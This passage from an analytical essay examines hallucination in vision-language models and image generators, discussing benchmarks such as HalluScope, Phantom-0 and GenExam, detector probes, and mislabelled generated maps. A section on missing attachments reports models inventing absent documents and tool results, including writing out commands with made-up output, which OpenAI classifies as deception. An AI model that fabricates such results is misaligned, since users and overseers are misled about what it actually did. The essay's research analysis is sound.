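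Disabling the heads changed the models' scores on POPE by no more than one percentage point. POPE's questions are about whether an object is present and don't assume that it is, so they contain no false claim to copy. Models' errors on POPE must therefore have another cause.

### Objects that would fit the scene

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to separate these causes with a benchmark called HalluScope. It uses everyday photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and asks four questions about each. These are the questions for a photograph of a baseball game, with the share of questions of each type that two of the models answered correctly:

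| Question | Object | Qwen2-VL-7B | Molmo-7B-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image contain a baseball bat? | Present | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Is a statue present in the image? | Absent and unrelated to the scene | 97.9% | 85.6% |
| Does the image contain a baseball cap? | Absent but plausible | 86.8% | 61.2% |
| What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter? | Absent, but the question assumes it is there | 59.3% | 29.1% |

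The other two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, followed the same pattern. Khayatan and colleagues treat the first two questions as a test of perception, which the models mostly pass. They attribute the drop on the third question to what models have learned about which objects go together, and the further drop on the fourth question to the instruction. They conclude that hallucinations in current models come mainly from text and background knowledge and much less from failures of vision.

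The evidence for the third step is less clear than they suggest. A plausible object is also more likely to resemble something in the picture. At a baseball game, for example, a batter's helmet looks like a cap, while nothing looks much like a statue. A model that reports a cap may be relying on its expectations or mistaking the helmet for a cap. Even if the mistake comes from the model's expectations, those expectations may not come from text. Vision encoders also learn from photographs in which caps and bats appear together, and Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge that encoders can hallucinate objects by themselves.

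The last two questions make a better comparison because they involve the same photograph and the same missing object but are worded differently. They are also scored differently, though. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random gets half of the third type right. To get the fourth type right, a model has to say, without being asked, that there is no cap, and random guessing would rarely produce that. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the harder task. But the waterlily study found the same effect with a different method, so the influence of the question's wording is well supported.

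### Why DocHallu and HalluScope point to different causes

DocHallu traces hallucination to the vision encoder, while HalluScope finds that vision is mostly sound. Differences between the models may contribute to this conflict, but differences between the images and tasks could explain it by themselves.

HalluScope's photographs show ordinary scenes, and its questions are about whole objects, such as a baseball bat, which a model can recognise from its outline. DocHallu's images show pages with missing or damaged information, where one lost digit can make an answer wrong. Gardella and colleagues note that many benchmarks for reading documents consist mostly of clean, modern pages, on which a model may do well partly by exploiting regularities in language. They say relying on these regularities may become a liability on badly degraded historical pages.

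DocHallu compares two versions of an image, so it can detect what happens when visual information disappears. HalluScope's most informative comparison keeps the image and changes the question, so it can detect the effect of wording. Neither result shows that the other cause is unimportant. Researchers could compare the two causes directly by asking neutral and misleading questions about both clean and damaged versions of the same images. If misleading questions increased false statements much more on damaged images than on clean ones, the two causes would be reinforcing each other.

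In the waterlily study, the models accepted false numbers more often when there were more objects to count, and they were also less confident about the image in those cases. When visual evidence is weak, models may rely more on the question or the language prior.

### Early and late errors

The balance between image and text could also shift as a model writes. Anand and colleagues measured how much next-word probabilities change when the image tokens are removed. The change is large at the start of an answer and shrinks sharply as the answer gets longer. They take this to mean that errors caused by vision come mostly early, and errors caused by text mostly later.

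Their method, CRoPS, applies this idea by comparing the model's predictions with those of two impaired versions, one without the important image tokens and one without the whole image and the important words. It lowers the probability of words that the impaired versions also favour. The correction based on missing words grows as the answer gets longer. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method lowered CHAIRₛ from 57.0 to 39.5 per cent.

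That result shows that the method works, but not that early and late errors have different causes. Anand and colleagues assume that they do when setting the strengths of the two corrections, and don't count errors of each kind at each point in the answer. Their measurement also has another explanation. Once a model has correctly written that a red cup stands on a wooden table, those words carry information from the photograph, so the model can rely less on the image tokens and still use as much information from the photograph.

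Chen and colleagues suggest another reason why hallucinations tend to come late in a caption. Models may mention large, obvious objects first and leave small or hidden ones, which are harder to recognise, until last. This fits their finding that LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in the caption when asked to begin with the least obvious objects. If they are right, a false object at the end of an ordinary caption may be a visual error. A text-driven error can also come early, and a model that describes four waterlilies can make one within the first few words.

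The claim that the cause changes from vision to text is plausible but needs a more direct test. Chen and colleagues' method of sorting errors could provide one. They give the model its own caption with a blank grey image and check whether it still predicts the false word. If it does, they classify the error as language-based. If not, the image contributed, though language may have too. Counting both kinds of error at each position in a caption would show whether language-based errors make up a larger share later in the caption.

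### Whether signs of hallucination carry over

If text-only and image-based errors have a common mechanism, a detector that learns to recognise one kind from a model's internal activity should also recognise the other. This is a demanding test, because detectors trained on text transfer poorly even between subject areas. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a language model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested such detectors in five models and six areas, including law, finance and science. Given a hallucinated answer and a correct one from the area it was trained on, a detector identified the hallucinated one 78 per cent of the time. In a different area, it did so only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

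*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about several other detectors. Their performance dropped substantially between datasets, even when both consisted of similar questions, and none transferred consistently. So a detector's failure to carry over from text to images wouldn't by itself show that images involve a special mechanism, because the same detector might also fail to carry over from general knowledge to law.

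Hallucination detectors for vision-language models can work well on the data they were built for. Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, combined many small detectors, each using a different part of a model's activity. Given one wrong and one right answer, the combined detectors picked out the wrong one 74 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. But they were trained and tested separately on each dataset, and any incorrect answer counted as a hallucination. On one dataset, the models were wrong about 80 per cent of the time. A detector might do well there by recognising hard questions, whether the difficulty lay in the image or in the knowledge needed to answer.

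There is some evidence that detectors of false statements transfer between image tasks and between models. *VIB-Probe* (2026) reports that a detector trained on POPE's questions about common objects also works on captions. *HalluWord* (2026) reuses a detector across six models, after using unlabelled answers to match one model's activity to another's. The average F1 score on the other models was between 49 and 54 per cent, depending on which model supplied the labels. These scores are far from reliable detection, but they suggest that the models' internal signs of a false word have something in common.

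Such transfer needs careful interpretation because several of Chen and colleagues' detectors relied on a word's position in the caption, a cue that carries over to any task in which errors come late, whatever causes them. When LLaVA-1.5-13B described small objects first, two detectors that relied heavily on position fell to near chance. Both had lost little accuracy when Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a grey rectangle, so they can hardly have been checking the caption against the image.

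They also compared detectors that read LLaVA-1.5-13B's internal activity with detectors that used only its output probabilities. The first kind did clearly better on language-based errors but had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the image. This suggests that the two kinds of error look different inside the model. If so, even a detector that worked on both text questions and captions might be detecting only the language-based errors in the captions.

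In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) try to correct hallucinations inside the model instead of detecting them. They pair a false caption with a true one for the same image and record the model's average activity for each. They then find the directions in which the two differ most, relative to how much true captions vary. A filter weakens activity along those directions in some of the language model's deeper layers. The basic filter multiplies activity in each direction by *τ*²/(*τ*² + *λ*), where *τ*² is the variation among true captions in that direction and *λ* is the variation in the differences between paired captions. If *λ* is four times *τ*², the activity keeps a fifth of its strength.

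Ali and colleagues report that the method reduces hallucinations in captions, in answers about videos, and in dialogue written by text-generating diffusion models. But this doesn't show that the errors share a mechanism, since the directions that need weakening could differ between settings.

If researchers built a filter from errors in text-only answers and it also improved captions, that would be more direct evidence that some errors about images come from the language model. But the filter might just make the model more cautious, so that it mentions fewer doubtful objects. That would lower CHAIRₛ whatever caused the errors. The attention heads that LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share are clearer evidence of the language model's role.

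### Shared causes and causes that need an image

Text-only models and vision-language models both have an incentive to guess, and both tend to accept what a question assumes and to write what usually follows the words so far. An image can change whether the output is false without changing the process that produces it. According to the waterlily study, a text-only model asked to describe four waterlilies can legitimately do so. If a model is given a photograph of three and complies with the same request, its description is false. Both kinds of model also lose detail when the input is converted to tokens, as the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK show, though a photograph has much more detail to lose.

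Other causes arise only when the model processes an image. The encoder may miss a spoon or confuse a helmet with a cap, or the language model may fail to use something the encoder registered correctly. These are the best candidates for errors with a pictorial origin, but only in the sense that the fault lies in processing a picture, since the faulty state inside the model need not be a picture.

For everyday photographs, the evidence counts against Mácha's word "primarily", because changing only the wording of a question can produce errors that the image didn't cause. His claim fits damaged documents better, but the language model still has to supply the invented price. How often each cause leads to errors in ordinary use depends on what people photograph and ask, so benchmarks with fixed images and questions can't measure it.

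## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Vision-language models sometimes describe images they were never given, so flaws in an image, such as a stain over a price, can't explain all their errors. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without supplying any, and most of the time the models described the images anyway. Asked what number a licence plate showed, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas.

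Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes nonexistent visual input without expressing doubt or marking the description as hypothetical. They don't count this as hallucination, because the model invents the input itself and not just a detail of it. If they are right, vision-language models make a kind of error that text-only models don't, although it isn't quite the one Mácha had in mind.

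### Phantom-0

Asadi and colleagues' test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to floor plans and paintings. They sent each question as plain text and didn't mention that the image was missing. GPT-5 then judged the responses, counting a response as a mirage if it neither pointed out the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. This criterion is rough, since it counts a one-word answer as a mirage but not a detailed invented answer that includes the word "probably".

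The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a kind of instruction that is common in evaluations. The rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models, presumably because the instruction implies that there is visual evidence.

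The invented details differed between models. GPT-5 identified a non-existent tissue slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. So the models weren't all recalling the same famous image that usually goes with the question.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. Diseases were more common in its answers than normal results and refusals combined, and some of them, such as heart attacks and melanoma, would need urgent treatment. The prompt encouraged this behaviour by falsely stating that one image was attached and asking for a final diagnosis. But a failed upload could produce a similar prompt, because some software adds a line about attachments automatically. The companies' own chat apps produced fewer mirages than the same models through the programming interface, but adding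 such a line brought the rates to similar levels.

### Accuracy without images

A model can also get the right answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 per cent) in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images. Its accuracy with images was 76.0 per cent, so its mirage score is 47.9/76.0, or 63 per cent. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) kept an average of 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images across six benchmarks.

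These scores overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. Each MMMU-Pro question has four options, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right and give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33 per cent. If we subtract 25 points from both accuracies, the score falls from 63 to 45 per cent. Guessing inflates scores more on VQA-RAD, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 80 per cent right with the scans would have a mirage score of 62.5 per cent by guessing at random without them.

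Asadi and colleagues also say that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, the model answered 32.1 per cent of questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042), and images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of medical expertise, it scored 37.9 per cent without images, and images added 39.9 points.

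Still, the models did much better than chance, and another experiment shows how much the wording of a question can reveal about its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10 per cent higher than radiologists on average. The model can't read X-rays, but it had 100,000 examples from which to learn which answers the test's questions tend to have. A high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model has used the image.

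When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that they had removed the image and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when they didn't mention that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. They suggest that a model behaving as though it had an image can exploit patterns that it doesn't use when it is openly guessing. That is possible, but asking for a guess may also make a model reason less carefully. A better control would be to tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to work out the answer as carefully as it can.

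Their remedy for benchmarks, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75 per cent of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, leaving 428. Lucky guesses account for part of the loss. If the three models guessed independently and at random, at least one would get a four-option question right 1 − 0.75³ = 58 per cent of the time.

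The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because they are the ones models got wrong when guessing from the text. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent on the full MicroVQA set but only 15.4 per cent on the remaining questions, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five options. A model can easily score below chance on such questions if it keeps its text-based guess after receiving the image. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures of visual ability.

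### Damaged, blank and wrong images

Researchers have also studied cases where the visual evidence is poor but not entirely missing. In one experiment, *Seeing without Looking* removes a random quarter, half or three quarters of the image tokens just before they enter the language model. The remaining tokens can still carry information about the whole scene, so the experiment is a better test of how much of an image a model needs than of what it does without one.

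Blacking out parts of the picture is a more selective test. When the correct answer to "Is there a spoon?" and similar questions was yes, the average probability of "yes" was 93 per cent with the original photograph. It fell to 77 per cent when only the object's pixels were black, although the outline could still reveal the object. It was 61 per cent when a black rectangle covered the object and its immediate surroundings, and 47 per cent when the whole image was black. Reliance on the surroundings and the question seems to increase gradually as more of the picture is blacked out, with no sudden change when the object disappears.

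Whether a model invents objects also depends on the task. Given a black image and the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered "no" to every POPE question. But when asked to describe black images, it mentioned an absent object in 95.5 per cent of its descriptions, compared with 32.8 per cent for ordinary images. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B did so in only 5.1 per cent of its descriptions of black images.

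In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples, including blank images and images unrelated to the question. They found mirage rates between 57 and 75 per cent. They then used a separate image-and-text encoder to check whether each image fitted its question, and withheld the answer if it didn't. This lowered the rate to 7.5 per cent without changing the models, so the input contained the evidence needed to detect a mismatch.

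Training can also reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that ordinary training never teaches a model how to respond when the evidence is missing or irrelevant, so the model answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. Additional training lowered mirage rates in ten models from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. It eliminated mirages about blank images. The remaining mirages were about wrong images from the right field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when the image was fine.

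### Whether there is a false image inside the model

When Gemini 3 Pro reports a Texas licence plate, it may have constructed something like an image of a plate and described it, or it may have written what often follows such a question. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, think both happen, and call the first "spurious images" and the second "textual biases".

They studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL, and looked for mirage-like behaviour even when the image was present. An answer doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they ran each question with and without it. They labelled the response given with the image mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model, when run without the image, said it couldn't answer. These labels are only a proxy, because a model that reads an X-ray correctly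 can still get the mirage-like label if it would have guessed correctly without the X-ray.

To keep the probes from just learning the questions' topics, Ben-Levi and colleagues reworded each question several times. They then kept pairs that had the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They used linear probes to predict the label from the model's activity, and a simple text classifier to predict it from the words of the response. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

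| Benchmark | Ovis, probe | Ovis, words only | Qwen, probe | Qwen, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75% | 62% | 72% | 59% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| MedXpertQA | 68% | 67% | 57% | 45% |

The probes detected some information that wasn't apparent from the words alone, most clearly on VQA-RAD. Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, reached 97 per cent for Ovis and 96 per cent for Qwen on that benchmark. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the labels also come from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

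Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoders. For the matched pairs, this result was guaranteed, because both members of a pair have the same image, and an encoder that never receives the question must produce the same output for both. The result for those pairs is therefore not evidence that mirages arise in the language model.

Their case for two mechanisms rests on the differences between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image to answer 98 per cent of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirage-like responses, compared with 58 per cent for MMMU-Pro and 50 per cent for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's text helps the model, as

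PHI = log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, this means the text of a typical MMMU-Pro question more than tripled the probability of the correct answer, while that of a typical VQA-RAD question lowered it by about a third. On VQA-RAD, mirage-like responses were more common when PHI was low. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that a model makes up a false image when the text isn't enough to answer the question.

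But PHI measures only whether the text favours the correct answer. A text-based habit of answering "yes" when the truth is "no" would also produce a low PHI, and would make the model give the same answer with and without the scan. The VQA-RAD results therefore fit textual biases as well as spurious images. The probe results also count against the proposed division. If questions that need an image triggered one mechanism and the rest triggered the other, probes trained on each group separately should have done better, but they didn't.

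Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. To find a spurious image, researchers would have to decode a specific invented detail, such as the position of a shadow on a lung, before the model wrote it, and then change it. If the detail were part of something like a picture, moving the shadow should also change its distance from everything else in the description, as moving a cup does in a drawing. If only one sentence changed, that would suggest a stored claim instead.

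### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations in two ways. They say a hallucination fills in unsupported details "within a valid epistemic frame", while a mirage creates a false frame by treating a non-existent image as part of the conversation. A mirage also need not involve anything false, since the final answer may be correct.

Philosophers have long disagreed about statements that presuppose something nonexistent. The standard example is "The present King of France is bald." Russell thought it was false, because on his analysis it says that France has exactly one king and that he is bald. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that it only presupposes a king, and that if there is no king, the question of whether it is true doesn't arise. Similarly, if there is no photograph, "The plate in the photograph reads BYR 3342" is false on Russell's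 view and neither true nor false on Strawson's.

This seems to matter for the definition by Liu and colleagues, which requires a false claim. If we follow Strawson, the sentence about the plate isn't false. But the definition's reference world includes the conversation history, so we can also check the presupposition that the user supplied a photograph, which is false. It is reasonable to hold the model to that presupposition. If a man without a brother says "My brother has sold his boat", he has misled his listeners about his family, whether or not we call the sentence false. Mirages are therefore hallucinations on this definition, at least if a response's presuppositions count as claims.

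The presupposition that there is an image usually comes from the user's question. People often accept what a speaker takes for granted, and someone who hears "My sister is picking me up" doesn't normally ask for proof that the speaker has one. But a user who asks about a photograph is relying on the model to look at it. HalluScope's question about the logo on a baseball cap also has a false presupposition. The main difference is that the photograph exists and only the cap is missing.

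A model can give a correct answer about an image it never received. Suppose a patient's X-ray fails to upload, and the model reports a shadow on the left lung and diagnoses pneumonia. The patient may really have pneumonia, and the description may even fit the X-ray, which is still on the patient's phone. The description has a target, because the patient is asking about a particular X-ray, but the model has received no information about it. If nobody ever took an X-ray, the description has no target and can't be accurate, although the diagnosis can still be true of the patient.

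Neither case separates mirages from hallucinations in general. Summarisation researchers used "hallucination" for any content that the source document didn't support, even if it was true. Missing targets aren't unique to mirages either. Asadi and colleagues give invented citations as an example of ordinary hallucination, but a model that invents an article and reports its findings is also describing something that doesn't exist.

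The distinction between a mirage and a false detail about a real photograph is still useful in practice. A mirage is a mistake about what the user sent, and it makes every later detail worthless as evidence, so there is no point in checking the details one by one. Software could prevent many mirages by checking that a file is attached before the model answers, but this check wouldn't prevent false details in a description of a real photograph.

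### Attachments that nobody sent

Suppose a user asks a text-only model to summarise an attached report but forgets to attach it, and the model replies that sales rose by 12 per cent. The model has treated the missing report as present and invented its contents, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the licence plate. If this happens, mirages aren't unique to vision.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test using 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8 per cent of cases, and the older Sonnet 4.6 did so in 80.8 per cent. Another 500 prompts required a tool that the model didn't have, such as a way to run code. Opus 4.6 avoided inventing results in only 26 per cent of these cases. Earlier models often wrote out both the command and its supposed output, which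 is much like describing an image that isn't there.

OpenAI has tested missing images alongside a failure that doesn't involve vision. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often models gave deceptive answers to questions about charts after the company removed the charts, and to questions that required browsing when the browsing tools were broken. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives similar figures for the next two versions, counting attempts to answer the chart questions:

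| Model | Chart removed | Browsing tools broken |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, flexible answer format | 54% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, strict answer format | 89% | 9% |

Both rates fell sharply from o3 to GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, including when an image was missing. For GPT-5.2, only the missing charts became a serious problem again. OpenAI attributes this partly to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the chart is missing. An answer of "7" presupposes a chart but doesn't describe one, so some of these answers are mirages only in a weak sense. But the rate was 54 per cent even when the answer format was flexible.

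The 9 per cent for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the high rates on Phantom-0, where it wrote a full report on a non-existent chest X-ray. OpenAI had trained the model on tasks much like the chart test, and that training may not have carried over to other kinds of image. The settings may also have differed, since Asadi and colleagues ran some versions of the models with little or no reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI classify this failure differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a test for "missing-context hallucinations", while OpenAI classifies answering questions about missing charts as deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or actions. OpenAI's label fits if the model internally represents that the chart is missing and answers anyway. If the model has no such representation, "hallucination" is the better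 word, although the output is the same.

These results show that models also invent missing material when no image is involved, but not that they do so equally often. A broken tool returns an error message, whereas nothing in the prompt marks where an image should have been. Anthropic's prompts with missing attachments are closer to Phantom-0 in this respect, but they involve different models and tasks. For a fair comparison, researchers could ask the same questions about numbers in an attached chart and an attached table, then remove both attachments and count how often each model still answers.

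## Generated pictures and maps that get the facts wrong

An image generator outputs a picture, so its mistakes are the best candidates for what Mácha calls pictorial hallucinations. But not every mistake makes a picture false. Suppose a user asks for a picture of an imaginary table with a cup and no spoon, and the generator adds a spoon. Asked for a map of Africa with every country labelled, it puts Nigeria in the middle of the Sahara. Asked for a picture of the first Moon landing in 1969, it shows three astronauts walking on the Moon.

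The picture with the spoon doesn't follow the instructions, but the table is imaginary, so the picture can't be wrong about it. The map is wrong about Africa, and the third picture is wrong about what happened in 1969, because Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. In Greenberg's terms, only the map and the Moon picture have targets. Unlike a photograph, a generated picture can get its target only from the request or from someone who later uses the picture to show how things are.

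Even when a picture has a target, not every wrong detail makes it false. If the Moon picture illustrated a children's book and showed a rock beside the ladder where there was none, few people would call it false, because the illustration, like the encyclopaedia's eagle, only has to fit one of many acceptable scenes. The rock becomes an error if someone passes the same picture off as a photograph from the mission.

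### Following the request and being true

Whether a picture is true is a separate question from whether it follows the user's request. If a user asks for a map of the United States with California as an island, a good response will show California falsely. If a user asks for a map of Africa and gets a perfect map of South America, the map is true but useless to that user.

Researchers who score image generators have to choose between these standards. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, uses both. Its scoring model is told to check the picture against factual criteria and common sense when the prompt is ordinary, but to give zero to a picture that "reverts to normal physics" when the prompt is counterfactual. A picture of an apple falling from a tree could therefore get full marks for an ordinary prompt and zero for a counterfactual one.

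*GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) compared street views generated by six open-weight models with real photographs of the places they were meant to show, 112 named blocks in 25 cities. Including street and neighbourhood names in the prompt made the pictures more like the right place, while GPS coordinates helped only slightly. Tan also scored each picture with CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. These scores were almost useless for telling whether a picture resembled the intended block. A picture can match the words "a street in New York City" very well without looking like any particular street there.

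A picture can also show a real place accurately but be wrong about the place it is meant to show. *Going PLACES* (2026), which collected failures that people in the Global South found in image generators, lists prompts such as "A morning in Delhi" that produced the Taj Mahal. The Taj Mahal is in Agra, so even a good likeness of it is false as a picture of Delhi. *EviScene* (2026) has a category for such errors. Its benchmark contains 10,174 images, 7,060 of which convey something false. It sorts errors by whether the event or relation was real, whether the visible details are correct, and whether the content appears in its true context. The classification ignores how an image was made, so an unedited photograph in the wrong context also counts as an error.

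### Maps with the wrong names

Just after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the technology news site The Register asked it for a map of the USA with each state named. *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that the states had the right sizes and shapes, but every name was wrong except Montana and Kansas. Oregon was "Onegon", Oklahoma was "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota was "Ternia". Language Log repeated the request and got more correct names, although Florida was now "FEORDA". Yet when Language Log asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, GPT-5's answer was perfect.

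At an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro in July 2026, the US State Department showed a map of Africa that mislabelled every country. According to *US map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026), a Reuters story in Gulf Times, the map showed Nigeria as landlocked in the Sahara, moved Mozambique to the Horn of Africa, and put Ivory Coast on the wrong side of the continent. The image had a watermark indicating that it came from OpenAI's tools.

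The two maps are wrong in different ways. The African map puts Nigeria, a real country, in the wrong place, but no state is called Ternia, so the American map doesn't misplace one. The label "Ternia" is false only if it means that people call the place Ternia, which is how most readers would take it. "Onegon" is milder still, since anyone who knows the country will recognise a misspelling.

A reader's comment on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) suggests that the shapes on the African map were drainage basins, the areas that drain into particular rivers and lakes, labelled as countries. The outline of the continent was fairly accurate, but the shape labelled Uganda had Lake Victoria in the middle, and the one labelled Côte d'Ivoire contained Lake Malawi. This is only one reader's reconstruction, but the lakes make it plausible. If it is right, the map was reasonable without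 its labels, and adding the names of countries made it false.

Greenberg quotes John Kulvicki's description of maps as "picture-language hybrids". The errors on these two maps are hybrids as well, because each depends on both a word and its position on the map.

Generated maps can also get shapes and connections wrong, such as whether two roads meet. Participants in *Generative AI in Map-Making* (2025) noticed both kinds of error (incorrect geometry and topology) when they examined generated maps. These errors are harder to notice than a garbled word like "Gelahbrin". When the model imitated the style of Swisstopo, Switzerland's national mapping agency, even experienced cartographers struggled to tell its map tiles from real ones consistently.

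### Who asserts a generated picture

The State Department said it took "full responsibility" for the confusion, and that a team member had produced the map while hastily changing the slides. By showing the map in a presentation, the department committed itself to what the map showed, even though probably nobody there believed that Nigeria is in the Sahara. *The Mirror* committed itself in much the same way to what its doctored front page showed.

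The map was already false of Africa while it was still on the team member's screen, before the department had asserted anything. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a cool room is likewise wrong, though it asserts nothing. So a generated map can be false without anyone asserting it, as long as something determines what it is supposed to show, as a request for a map of Africa does.

It is less clear whether the model itself asserts what it draws. The same Language Log post from 2025 describes asking GPT-5 for a timeline of US presidents. The model drew one with invented names, then wrote that "the generated timeline contains incorrect and fictional names" and offered to try again. It was still getting names wrong after several more attempts. A person who hands over a drawing and says it is wrong hasn't asserted what the drawing shows, so if GPT-5 asserted anything in that exchange, it was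 the written comment.

*False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) comes closer to getting a generator to assert something with a picture. It gave GPT-Image-2, Grok Imagen 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Flash a claim and asked them to show in a single image whether the claim was accurate, false or uncertain. A program then transcribed any words in the image, and GPT-5.4 worked out the verdict from the transcript and the image. As Crane would expect, the generator needs writing or a symbol such as a red cross to express "this claim is false".

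### Factual benchmarks

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GenExam*, set 17 models 1,000 drawing tasks in the style of exams, across ten subjects. Each task comes with a correct image and an average of 6.9 scoring points, such as "Does the molecule contain exactly 8 carbon atoms?" GPT-5 marked the drawings with the correct image beside them. The strict score is the percentage of drawings with every point right and full marks for spelling, consistency and readability. The relaxed score gives partial credit, with 70 per cent of the weight on the scoring points. These are some of the results:

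| Model | Geography, strict | Geography, relaxed | History, strict | History, relaxed | All subjects, strict | All subjects, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.8 | 96.5 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 70.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.6 | 92.5 | 51.2 | 90.9 | 42.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 15.9 | 73.9 | 2.4 | 67.4 | 13.1 | 62.2 |
| FLUX.2 max | 15.2 | 76.3 | 7.3 | 68.0 | 8.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 6.1 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 1.5 | 35.3 |

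OpenAI's strict score in geography rose from 16 per cent with GPT-Image-1 to 61 per cent with GPT-Image-1.5. The history scores are less certain. They move in steps of about 2.4 points, which suggests that there were only about 41 history tasks. As with the map of 200 towns, a drawing with one error can fail the strict standard and still do well on the relaxed one.

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 600 prompts for charts and other infographics. Each prompt contained all the data to be shown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 5,259 yes-or-no questions about each model's pictures. The best model, Nano Banana Pro, passed 90 per cent of the questions, but only 49 per cent of its infographics passed every question. With nearly nine questions per infographic, about 40 per cent (0.9⁸·⁸) would have passed them all if errors fell at random, so the errors were somewhat concentrated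 in the same pictures.

Data completeness, which is whether all the required items appear, was among the weakest areas at 21 per cent. A missing bar generally makes a chart false, because the absence rule usually applies to charts. Readers expect a chart of the ten largest cities to include all ten. But this benchmark measures how well the image matches the prompt, so an infographic about invented data could get a perfect score.

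*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard closer to truth. Its larger set has 1,622 prompts about 240 points of knowledge. One prompt is for a picture of a torii gate at the entrance of a traditional Japanese shrine. To pass, the picture must meet three conditions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro checks: it contains a gate, the gate has a torii's pillars and crossbars rather than, say, the eaves of a Chinese archway, and the surroundings suggest a shrine. The prompt doesn't specify a particular shrine, so a picture that fails misrepresents a kind of thing, as a picture of a four-legged eagle would.

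Yu and colleagues compared ten models on part of the set, and Google's Nano Banana 2 did best. Midjourney V7 was among the weakest, although it made attractive pictures. Models generally drew the right objects but had more trouble with relations between them and with labels, formulas and arrows. In a result like Tan's, CLIP's ratings in mathematics and other formal sciences had a slightly negative correlation with people's judgements of correctness (−0.09), compared with 0.76 for the checklist.

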